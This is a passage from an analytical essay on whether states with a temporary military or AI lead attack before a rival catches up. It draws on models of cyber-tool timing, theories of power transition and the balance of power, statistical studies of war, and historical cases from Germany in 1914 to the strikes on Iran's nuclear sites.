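One of their cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and probably delayed Iran by about six months. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low because it used four zero-day exploits. (If each flaw had an 80 per cent chance of lasting a year and the worm needed all four, it would have had only a 41 per cent chance of still working after a year.) It was stealthy enough to go undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a bomb than afterwards. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers apparently did use the worm as soon as they could.

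The case fits the model, but it is a weak test because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after the event. Their explanation of everyday Chinese cyber espionage is even more flexible, since they suggest that China may have expected its tools to have a short life, or some of its targets to be slow to notice.

Axelrod and Iliev find one case that goes against the model. In 2010 China halted rare-earth exports to Japan after a dispute over a detained fishing captain, although it could probably have kept that threat in reserve for years. They think China wasted the threat, because importers then began to invest in other suppliers. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, so it had used up less of its leverage than Axelrod and Iliev thought. Still, a government that uses a long-lasting advantage in a minor dispute is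 not timing its moves carefully.

### A lead in AI-enabled cyber tools

AI could shorten the useful life of cyber tools. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for software flaws, someone else is more likely to find and report any given flaw, so persistence falls and owners use their tools sooner. AI that finds flaws easily should have the same effect on a larger scale. The article's benchmarks come from a slower period, when other researchers had independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which put persistence close to 1. If defenders' AI fixed half of the remaining flaws in an attacker's stock every six months, persistence over a year would be 0.25. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the owner should then use a tool at once, whatever the stakes.

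A patch closes one of the leader's ways into a network, but a follower that copies the AI system that finds the flaws also takes away the leader's wider advantage in finding them, because it can then search both its own networks and the leader's. If the follower reproduces each such system eight months later, the leader's advantage from any one system lasts eight months at most. The leader may have a better system by then, in which case it loses little by using the flaws the old one found. Whether or not it expects to have a better system, it has good reason to use those flaws early.

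Early use at low stakes mostly means espionage and sabotage, not invasion. Fast decay therefore suggests more cyber operations in peacetime, but is a weaker guide to when a state would start a war. A state planning a war can also choose when the stakes will be high, whereas the owner of a cyber tool in Axelrod and Iliev's model has to wait for events. If the follower means to attack in 3.6 years, it would want tools ready for that day. A tool with an annual persistence of 0.9 has about a two-thirds chance of lasting that long. At a persistence of 0.25, the chance is under 1 per cent. The follower would then have to keep finding new ways in until the day it attacked, so its current skill at finding flaws would matter more than its stockpile.

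A follower that has already broken into the leader's power grids or military networks might feel pressure to act before near parity. If the leader's next AI model is likely to find and close those openings, the follower has to use them soon or lose them, even though the rest of its forces are still getting stronger. This becomes a reason for war only if the break-ins matter more to the outcome than a few more years of catching up would.

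Pruet and colleagues extend the worry about decay to secrets in general. A capable enough AI system could work out some technical secrets without espionage. Britain's signals intelligence agency, for example, secretly invented public-key cryptography, and outsiders invented it independently years later. If AI shortens the life of such secrets, a state has less reason to save a hidden advantage for a distant war. Pruet and colleagues present this as an open question.

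### Whether to reveal a secret capability

A government can use a hidden advantage without attacking, by showing it to a rival to deter or impress them, but this carries a similar risk of spoiling the advantage. Earlier scholars mostly held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can make it worthwhile. In their account, a state hides a capability that is unique and easy to counter, but is more likely to reveal one that others could duplicate anyway or that the adversary would struggle to counter.

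Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples of both. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and American forces needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, Washington released intercepted radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Other countries could intercept such traffic too, and changing the Soviet air defence system's procedures would have been slow and expensive.

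Like submarine tracking, an individual exploit can be countered once it is revealed, because a defender who learns of it can fix the flaw. A general ability to find flaws with AI is harder to counter, because no patch removes it and many organisations are slow to update their software. While only the leader has that ability, it has a reason to keep it secret. Once the follower has a similar system, the leader has less to protect and more reason to show what it can do. If this is right, the leader hides most when it is furthest ahead. A follower that judges the gap by what it can see will then tend to underestimate it, and may believe it has reached near parity in fielded capability when it has matched only what the leader displays.

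A state can also reveal part of a capability and conceal the rest. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but misled them about how. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure can lead a rival to spend money countering a capability it only partly understands. A leader in AI might announce that its systems can break into a certain type of military network but not name the flaws they exploit, though the follower could dismiss the claim as a bluff.

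Reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) points out that when a weapon is kept secret, crews who can't practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly, and it may not work at all. A cyber tool that has never been tried on a live target has the same weakness. A follower that saved its best cyber tools until it caught up would not know how many of them still worked.

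## Are wars more frequent between states of nearly equal power?

If governments waited for parity before attacking, or struck just before a rival reached it, wars should be more common between states of similar strength. The best-known studies of wars since 1816 do find more war between rough equals than between very unequal states, but researchers still dispute whether equality itself is the cause.

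### Two opposite predictions

Balance-of-power theorists such as Quincy Wright, Hans Morgenthau and John Mearsheimer expect an even balance to keep the peace, because neither side can count on winning, so both limit their demands. Wright thought that a world of only two states would be very unstable unless they were almost equal in power or hard for each other to reach.

A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. When one state is far ahead, he wrote, "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. In his power transition theory, the dominant state arranges the rules of international politics to suit itself and its friends. Other countries industrialise later and begin to catch up. A rising state that likes the existing rules has little reason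 to fight over them, as when the United States overtook Britain.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, explains why intuition can't settle the dispute. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept a given demand, which favours peace. But its rival knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. Organski stressed the weaker side's willingness to give way, while the balance-of-power theorists stressed the stronger side's growing demands.

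### Organski and Kugler's table

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the strongest states of each period, which they called contenders, in pairs over spans of roughly twenty years. They measured power by national output and treated two states as equal if the weaker produced at least 80 per cent as much as the stronger. The wars in their dataset, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (1986), include the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

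| Power of the two contenders | Periods without a major war | Periods with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five entries for war in the table come from pairs in which one state was overtaking the other, but so do five of the entries for peace. No wars occurred between equal states when neither was overtaking the other. Taken at face value, the table supports the idea that a change of rank is dangerous, but not that lasting parity is.

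Twenty observations are too few to support a firm conclusion, though. If overtaking made no difference and the five wars fell at random among the 16 periods of equality, all five would still land in the overtaking row about 6 per cent of the time. The entries also aren't independent, because a world war can involve more than one pair of contenders. And five wars in ten periods of overtaking would be consistent with a true risk of war anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths.

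The theory is also unsteady on when the war starts, which is the point that matters most here. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. After examining the data, he and Kugler concluded that the challenger fought after it had passed the dominant state. DiCicco and Levy review four decades of this research in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999). They see progress in some of it, such as Douglas Lemke's extension of the theory to regional hierarchies of states, but find the theory weak on the timing and initiation of war. A challenger that is still gaining would usually do better to wait, and the theory has no settled account of why it doesn't.

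Graham Allison's "Thucydides Trap" is a looser version of the idea. It refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Allison counted 16 such rivalries in five centuries, 12 of which ended in war. He chose cases in which a power was rising, so the count doesn't show how often comparable states fought when neither was rising. It also provides little evidence of whether the rivals fought at parity, before it or long after.

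### Copeland's declining state

Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), expects the dominant state to start the war when it believes it is about to lose its military superiority. He argues that a rising state gains by waiting, so it has no reason to hurry. The danger is greatest when the dominant state leads in armed forces but trails in what produces them over time, such as population, industry and territory, because it then sees its decline as steep and irreversible. Copeland interprets Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914 this way.

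In Copeland's theory, how large a lead a declining state needs before it attacks depends on the number of great powers. Where there are several, it has to be much stronger than any one of them, because it may end up fighting most of them, and the survivors could profit from a war that exhausts it. If there are only two, it may attack even when it is merely the other's equal, since it has just one serious opponent to beat. A contest between the United States and China looks more like the two-power case, so the theory doesn't rule out an attack by the leader at near parity.

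Copeland and Organski can both cite the same wars as evidence, because a challenger's rise is also a dominant state's decline. They disagree about which state chose to fight, and data on national output can't show which state that was. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* finds that declining democracies have reacted differently to rising autocracies than to rising democracies. This is a further problem for Copeland, because a theory based only on power would not predict that difference.

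### Tests on larger samples

Great-power wars are too few for much statistical work, so later researchers studied every pair of states in every year. This gives them hundreds of thousands of observations, but wars begin in far fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Bremer (1992) studied the outbreak of interstate war among all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. When he tested each factor separately, the results mostly matched his expectations, and pairs that were approximately equal in power were more prone to war. He then considered the factors together and ranked the conditions that characterize a dangerous pair. Sharing a border ranked first, followed by the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of democracy. The absence of an overwhelming power advantage ranked fifth, ahead only of the presence of a major power.

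Researchers in this tradition often define an "overwhelming" advantage as about ten to one. Bremer's result therefore separates extremely unequal pairs of states from all others, and a pair in which one state is twice as strong falls in the same dangerous group as an evenly matched pair. This matters for AI because if the United States went from a modest lead in fielded forces to near parity with a rival, the pair would stay in that group.

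Studies can also mistake the effect of size for an effect of equality. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and incentive to enter military conflicts, and that most studies don't account for this properly. Two tiny states on different continents may be equally powerful but unable to fight each other, while two very large powers can reach each other and have conflicting interests in many places. The United States and China would face this risk from their size whichever of them was ahead.

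Bennett and Stam's *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004) applies the same tests to more than a dozen explanations of war and finds that none dominates. This suggests treating the balance of power as one of many influences on the risk of war.

Other researchers have tested whether shifts in relative power, instead of its level, make war more likely. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) measured how often the preventive motive was present when wars were fought and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect. Relative power is always changing, so many pairs of states will include one that could fear decline, and nearly all of these pairs stay at peace.

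Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, objected that earlier work used the power states actually had, while the theory concerns what leaders expect. They forecast each state's future power statistically and used the forecast to estimate its future chance of winning a war. When a state's expected chance rose, the other state in the pair was more likely to start a war against it. This is the best statistical support for the preventive motive, and it is consistent with Copeland's view of who attacks. However, because the forecast is the researchers' own, it shows what a government could have expected from the data, which may differ from what a frightened cabinet did expect.

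Neither result is specific to parity. A state has something to fear if it expects its rival to grow from half its strength to two thirds, or to go from level to well ahead.

### Powell's mismatch

The statistical studies that Powell reviewed contradict one another. Siverson and Tennefoss found that an even balance of power was more stable, while Kim and Moul found more stability when one side was much stronger. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even balance was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Two other groups found no significant relationship, and Mansfield found that war was least likely when the distribution of power was either very even or very uneven.

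Powell suspects that all of them left out how benefits are already distributed. Whether a state wants to fight depends on what it could win by force compared with what it already has. A weak state that has little may be content, and so may a strong state that has a lot. The risk of war arises when the distribution of power no longer matches the distribution of benefits.

In Powell's model, two states can trade offers indefinitely, and either can attack instead. Suppose the follower would win a war with probability *p* and currently has a share *q* of what they dispute. Both know *p*, but each is unsure how costly the other would find a war. In his worked example, each treats every value of the other's cost from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

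If *p* is greater than *q*, the follower may prefer war to the status quo, so the leader has to decide how much to offer. The follower will reject a share *x* and attack if its cost of fighting is below *p* − *x*, which happens with probability *p* − *x*. A larger offer makes war less likely but may give away more than the follower would have settled for, so the leader usually accepts some risk. Suppose the follower has even odds of winning and currently holds a share of 0.3. If war would cost the leader less than 0.6, the leader offers nothing more and runs a 20 per cent risk of attack. If war would cost the leader 0.8, the leader raises the follower's share to 0.4, which halves the risk to 10 per cent.

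Averaged over all the costs the leader might have, the probability of war is

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

as long as the mismatch is no more than a half. Beyond that it stays at one quarter. The same formula applies when *p* is less than *q*, except that the leader is then the dissatisfied side and the one that might attack.

| Follower's share of the benefits | Probability of war if its chance of winning is 0.3 | Probability of war if its chance of winning is 0.5 |
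|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

War becomes more likely when a weaker state catches up in power but still has a small share of the benefits, as Organski expected. If the state already has an equal share, catching up removes the danger of war, as balance-of-power theorists expected. A study that pools the two kinds of case could therefore find almost any relationship between parity and war.

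The figure of one quarter depends on the range of costs that Powell chose. His central result, that war is least likely when the distribution of power matches the distribution of benefits, holds for any states that are risk-neutral or risk-averse. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) model military power separately from political power, which determines what each side can get without fighting. They also find that a mismatch between the two is a key driver of war.

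Powell's model is limited to two states with a fixed balance of power, so it covers a mismatch that already exists but not the commitment problem that arises when a state expects one. It also assumes that states bargain and do not make sudden seizures. Powell contrasts it with a 1992 conference paper in which Fearon modelled a state that takes something and leaves its rival to accept the loss or fight. In that model the balance of power has no effect on the probability of war, because a stronger state takes more. A follower planning to seize territory quickly might be closer to Fearon's case.

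The idea is also hard to test, because a researcher would need to measure how much each government values the status quo, in every pair and every year. Powell points out that, for risk-neutral states, one existing measure amounts to assuming an even split everywhere. Power transition researchers have the same problem measuring dissatisfaction, which they have inferred from alliances or from unusual military build-ups. But a build-up may mean that a government is already preparing for war, in which case it explains little.

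### What carries over to a gap in AI

Most of these studies measure power with an index from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on wars and states. The index averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military personnel and military spending. It has no component for technology. By the early 2000s China scored higher than the United States, although American forces were far better equipped. On this index, the overtaking that power transition theorists worry about happened more than two decades ago. Military spending is also missing for about 14 per cent of the entries between 1816 and 2001.

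*The Balance of Power and War*, a course text, describes a better measure by Carroll and Kenkel (2019), who used machine learning to estimate from the index's components which side would win a given war. The same text notes that the measures correlate strongly, so a researcher's choice among them seldom changes the results much. That is reassuring for studies of all pairs of states, where most of the variation is between large and small countries, but less so for comparisons of two large countries of similar power, where small differences between measures can decide which one is ahead. An estimate trained on past wars also can't measure how much a better AI model would have helped.

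A harder problem is that the data are too coarse to capture a brief period of parity. The index has one value a year, and Organski and Kugler looked at spans of about twenty years. Suppose a follower's models were eight months behind the leader's in January, caught up in June and were eight months behind again by December. The annual figures would show no change, so if a government went to war in June because of the AI balance, the data would not show why.

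The models of war discussed earlier imply that a rapid shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that a slow, persistent shift can also lead to war, sometimes after a delay. The shifts it considers are the decades-long ones of power transition theory. When a gap in AI models closes and reopens with each release, the shifts are fast but not persistent, and the historical data contain little that resembles them. If AI gave one side a rapid and lasting improvement in fielded forces, the models of war would predict more danger than anything in the historical data on steel and energy suggests.

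Powell's result is easier to apply to AI, because *p* is the chance of winning a war, whatever gives a state that chance. If AI changes fielded forces enough to change *p*, the effect depends on what each side already has. A follower that has much less than it could win by force becomes more dangerous as it grows stronger, while one that already gets what it wants through trade and diplomacy may have nothing to gain by fighting. AI could also raise a country's income and influence along with its military strength, in which case what it has would stay close to what it could win by force.

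AI has little effect on Bremer's other conditions. The United States and China share no land border, which lowers the risk of war between them. They are also major powers with no alliance, and neither is overwhelmingly stronger than the other, which raises the risk. None of this would change if a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model.

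## What have states with a temporary military lead done?

Statistics can't show why a state attacked while its rival was gaining, but in a few cases historians can read what leaders told each other as they decided. Before both world wars, German leaders discussed how their military advantage would shrink if they waited. American leaders had similar discussions in the late 1940s and early 1960s, and both times decided not to attack.

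### Germany in 1914

Germany's advantage in 1914 was speed. The French and Russian armies together outnumbered Germany's, but its generals planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn east before Russia had fully mobilised. Russia's "Great Programme", which became law that summer, threatened this plan. It would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, while new railways, built with French loans, would bring troops to the German border sooner. The generals could therefore expect to lose their advantage by about 1917.

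Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and should come sooner rather than later. Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of about 18 months because the navy wasn't ready, so the army and navy disagreed on the best moment. According to Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and urged him to bring about a war while Germany could still win.

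Jagow wrote this account after the war, when he had reason to blame the army. His letter of 18 July 1914 to Germany's ambassador in London is better evidence. In it he said that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came, because within a few years Russia would be ready and would crush Germany by weight of numbers.

Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war for world power and used the July crisis to start it. Others think Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk. In their view, he backed Austria against Serbia hoping Russia would stay out, and accepted the danger of a wider war because he thought Germany would do better in 1914 than in 1917. Bethmann said in 1918 that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers*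 (2012), spreads responsibility across all the powers.

Germany's behaviour in 1905 suggests that a temporary military lead was not enough by itself to make it attack. Defeat by Japan and a revolution at home had left Russia almost unable to fight, and its recovery was foreseeable. Germany had a larger advantage then than in 1914 but did not attack. By 1914 German leaders had become convinced that war with Russia was coming anyway, and a crisis gave them an ally to support and a chance to blame Russia for the war.

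### Hitler's deadline of 1943 to 1945

On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his foreign minister and military chiefs that Germany needed more territory and had to take it by 1943–45 at the latest. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the meeting five days later. Germany had started to rearm before its neighbours, but Hitler expected that after the mid-1940s the other powers would have caught up and German weapons would be going out of date. He was prepared to move earlier if civil conflict paralysed France or France went to war with another country.

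The war minister, Blomberg, and the army's commander, Fritsch, warned that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. By early February 1938 Hitler had removed both men, along with the foreign minister.

A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), dismissed Hitler's speech as a manoeuvre to win support for arms spending. He pointed out that events did not follow the speech's scenarios. Other historians have treated it as good evidence of Hitler's aims, though it is a poor guide to his timing, since war came in 1939.

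By then Hitler had more reason to think time was against him. In August 1939 he told his commanders that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years and that its favourable position would not last. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), gives this reasoning great weight, because British and French rearmament was accelerating and both could draw on American industry. Richard Overy argues that Hitler expected Britain and France to back down over Poland. If so, Hitler was timing a local war and misjudged how far it would spread.

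In both readings, Hitler already wanted territory, and the window affected only when he would try to take it. His war was therefore largely opportunistic, whereas in 1914 fear of Russia also gave Germany much of its motive.

### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials knew the monopoly would end but misjudged when. Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000). As late as July 1949, American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

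Some senior American officers wanted to strike first. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", so that it could attack before an enemy did serious damage. It proposed a law requiring the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these passages for President Truman and noted that the decision was political, but did not argue against them. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and he never adopted the policy.

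The board's wording could cover preventive attacks as well as preemptive ones. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, was more explicit. He had argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. In 1950 he recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief relieved him of his post. Just before that, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, had said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Both men spoke about a year after the American nuclear monopoly ended.

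The American atomic monopoly was also much weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a military committee studied what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would do. Gentile reports that the committee concluded the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will, and might unite people behind their government. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. An American attack would probably have started a long war in which America's allies could be invaded.

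By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. It was therefore much better prepared for atomic war after losing its monopoly than during most of it. A president who wanted to attack when the US military advantage was greatest would have had good reason to wait until the monopoly had ended. But waiting also gave the Soviet Union time to build its own bombs.

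Explanations of American restraint tend to stress either weakness or morality. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who argued for preventive war, and says the argument failed probably mainly because Americans were morally averse to starting wars. The diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler also weakened the case, since there was less reason to fight now if Stalin might never attack. NSC 68, a government strategy review of April 1950, gave both moral and military reasons against a surprise attack, saying that many Americans would find it repugnant and that it was unlikely to force the Soviet Union to surrender.

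It is hard to tell whether the United States held back because it had too few bombs or because of moral objections. If too few bombs had been the only obstacle, support for an attack should have grown with the stockpile. But the danger of Soviet retaliation also grew in those years, so continued restraint doesn't prove that moral objections were decisive.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks American officials were more tempted by preventive war than most accounts suggest. His article *A Wasting Asset* traces their thinking about it from 1949 to 1954. In September 1953, President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

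In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) discuss a later book in which Trachtenberg returns to the subject. Richard Betts credits him with admitting that the evidence had changed his mind about how common the motive was. But Betts also thinks that Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preventive and preemptive war and seems a little too sympathetic to preventive logic. Robert Jervis cautions more broadly that historians who look for a coherent strategy can miss how often leaders improvise and contradict themselves. A general's memorandum in favour of attack is evidence that the idea had supporters, but it doesn't show that a president nearly acted on it.

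### The United States and China's first bomb

In the early 1960s, American analysts expected China to test its first nuclear weapon in 1964 or 1965. President Kennedy feared the test would be the worst event of the decade. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified records to trace the plans he and his advisers made to prevent it.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options against China's nuclear programme, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. Their covering memorandum called overt force "unrealistic" and warned of retaliation if the United States acted alone. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated. Kennedy therefore had his envoy in Moscow ask that July whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no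 interest and said that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained.

US officials kept looking for a way to act without him. In September they discussed an airborne commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier, doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

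Most of this planning took place before anyone had analysed in detail what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in 1963. He concluded that it would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, because China could not hit back at American territory if the United States attacked it. He expected Beijing to use its bomb for political influence and to deter attack. In terms of Fearon's model, Johnson was arguing that the bomb would barely reduce America's chance of winning a war, so America had almost no motive to attack preventively.

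His second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself. An attack might discourage India and Japan from seeking their own bombs, but it would delay China's nuclear program by only about four or five years. The United States might not know where all the sites were. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and would probably rebuild underground. Johnson advised against attacking unless China first committed major aggression.

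On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson approved their recommendation that day. They also proposed approaching Moscow again, but that approach failed. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The test showed that an attack might have failed. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and they had wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as the source. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson had described that plant as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, but it was already producing. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the material for the first bomb untouched. The CIA had also predicted in August that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year.

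McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, later described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Burr and Richelson reject this because the records include contingency plans for air attacks and show that Bundy led much of the effort. Kennedy's intentions are less certain. The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy had any specific action in mind when he sent his envoy to Moscow, and Kennedy was killed before Robert Johnson finished the second study.

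Several things held Lyndon Johnson back, and historians can't easily rank them. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace, he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and he had no Soviet partner. He may also have accepted the State Department's view, argued by Robert Johnson, that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected in December 1964 that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to how an attack might discourage other countries from building bombs. India tested a nuclear device ten years later, though Japan never has.

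### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had a few dozen at most. But China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and was working on longer-range missiles, so the Soviet lead would shrink. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March, Moscow began to hint at an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack.

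Washington did not encourage Moscow. According to Henry Kissinger's memoirs, President Nixon told his advisers that month that the United States could not allow China to be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union. In September the Soviet prime minister met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks opened in October.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, includes the Soviet threat against China among the cases in which a state seriously considered attacking a country that already had nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat. If Moscow was bluffing to bring China to the negotiating table, the bluff worked, and the Soviet Union benefited from its lead without a war. It is unclear when Soviet leaders expected their lead to lose its value, or whether they thought much about it. The border fighting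 may have worried them more.

The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China, and each approached the other first. The United States wanted Soviet help in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union tried to find out in 1969 whether the Americans would stay out. Neither got the answer it wanted. A third power could make a preventive attack much riskier, or gain from the damage the two sides did to each other.

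### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

Estimating how often leaders attack requires more than a few famous crises. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The attackers included states that weren't great powers or had no nuclear weapons, but all were trying to keep a rival from gaining a new military capability, or at least to damage its programme.

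Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. The British and their allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway several times. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), count only two peacetime strikes up to that year, Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

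Governments also considered attacks they never carried out. Indira Gandhi approved a plan in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not agree. In 1994 the United States came close to bombing North Korea's nuclear sites before the two countries reached a deal.

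Fuhrmann and Kreps find that earlier violent conflict between two states makes an attack more likely. Their coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of about 1.006, and other researchers got the same result from the original data and code. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Highly authoritarian states are also more likely to be attacked than democracies, apparently because other governments trust them less with nuclear weapons.

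Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not generally deter attackers that see a serious threat. Individual cases suggest that such fears sometimes matter. India feared that the world would condemn it for bombing Pakistan's plant. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. Israel, which felt more threatened, bombed it. A government may be willing to accept severe retaliation or condemnation only when it believes that its survival is at stake.

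The timing of attacks fits the idea of a closing window. A statistical study described by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, especially if it has territorial disputes. Once it has the weapons, the risk falls sharply, though not below that of states that never sought them. Leaders seem to act shortly before a rival gets nuclear weapons, as Bas and Coe's model predicts.

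### The strikes on Iran

The strikes on Iran are a more recent test of these findings. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread its nuclear programme across many sites, some of them possibly secret. Fuhrmann and Kreps added that an attack might still happen.

By 2025 the first of these conditions had changed. Iran and Israel had fired directly at each other twice in 2024, and Israeli strikes that October had damaged Iran's air defences. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group Iran had counted on to retaliate. Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade.

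On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a bomb within a very short time. That spring, American intelligence had judged that Iran was not building one. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, which Israel could not easily destroy alone.

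Israel had both a preventive and an opportunistic reason to act that month. It feared Iran was approaching a threshold, and it had an unusually good chance to attack with few losses before Iran rebuilt its defences.

Estimates of how much time the strikes gained differed from the start. An early American military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had removed the threat. A leading state that can only delay its rival may have to choose between attacking repeatedly and accepting the loss of its lead.

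### What separated attack from restraint

The cases differ in how much the leader feared losing and in whether it had an attack that looked likely to work.

| Leader and rival | What the leader feared | Prospects of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Certain defeat in a later war | Generals expected to win | War |
| Germany and its neighbours, 1939 | Losing the chance to expand | Good against Poland | War |
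| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Atomic attack on American cities | Poor, with few bombs and Western Europe exposed | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Disputed within the government | Doubtful, with gaps in intelligence | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A stronger nuclear neighbour | Uncertain, with a risk of retaliation | Threats, then talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | National destruction | Good against a single reactor | Air raid |
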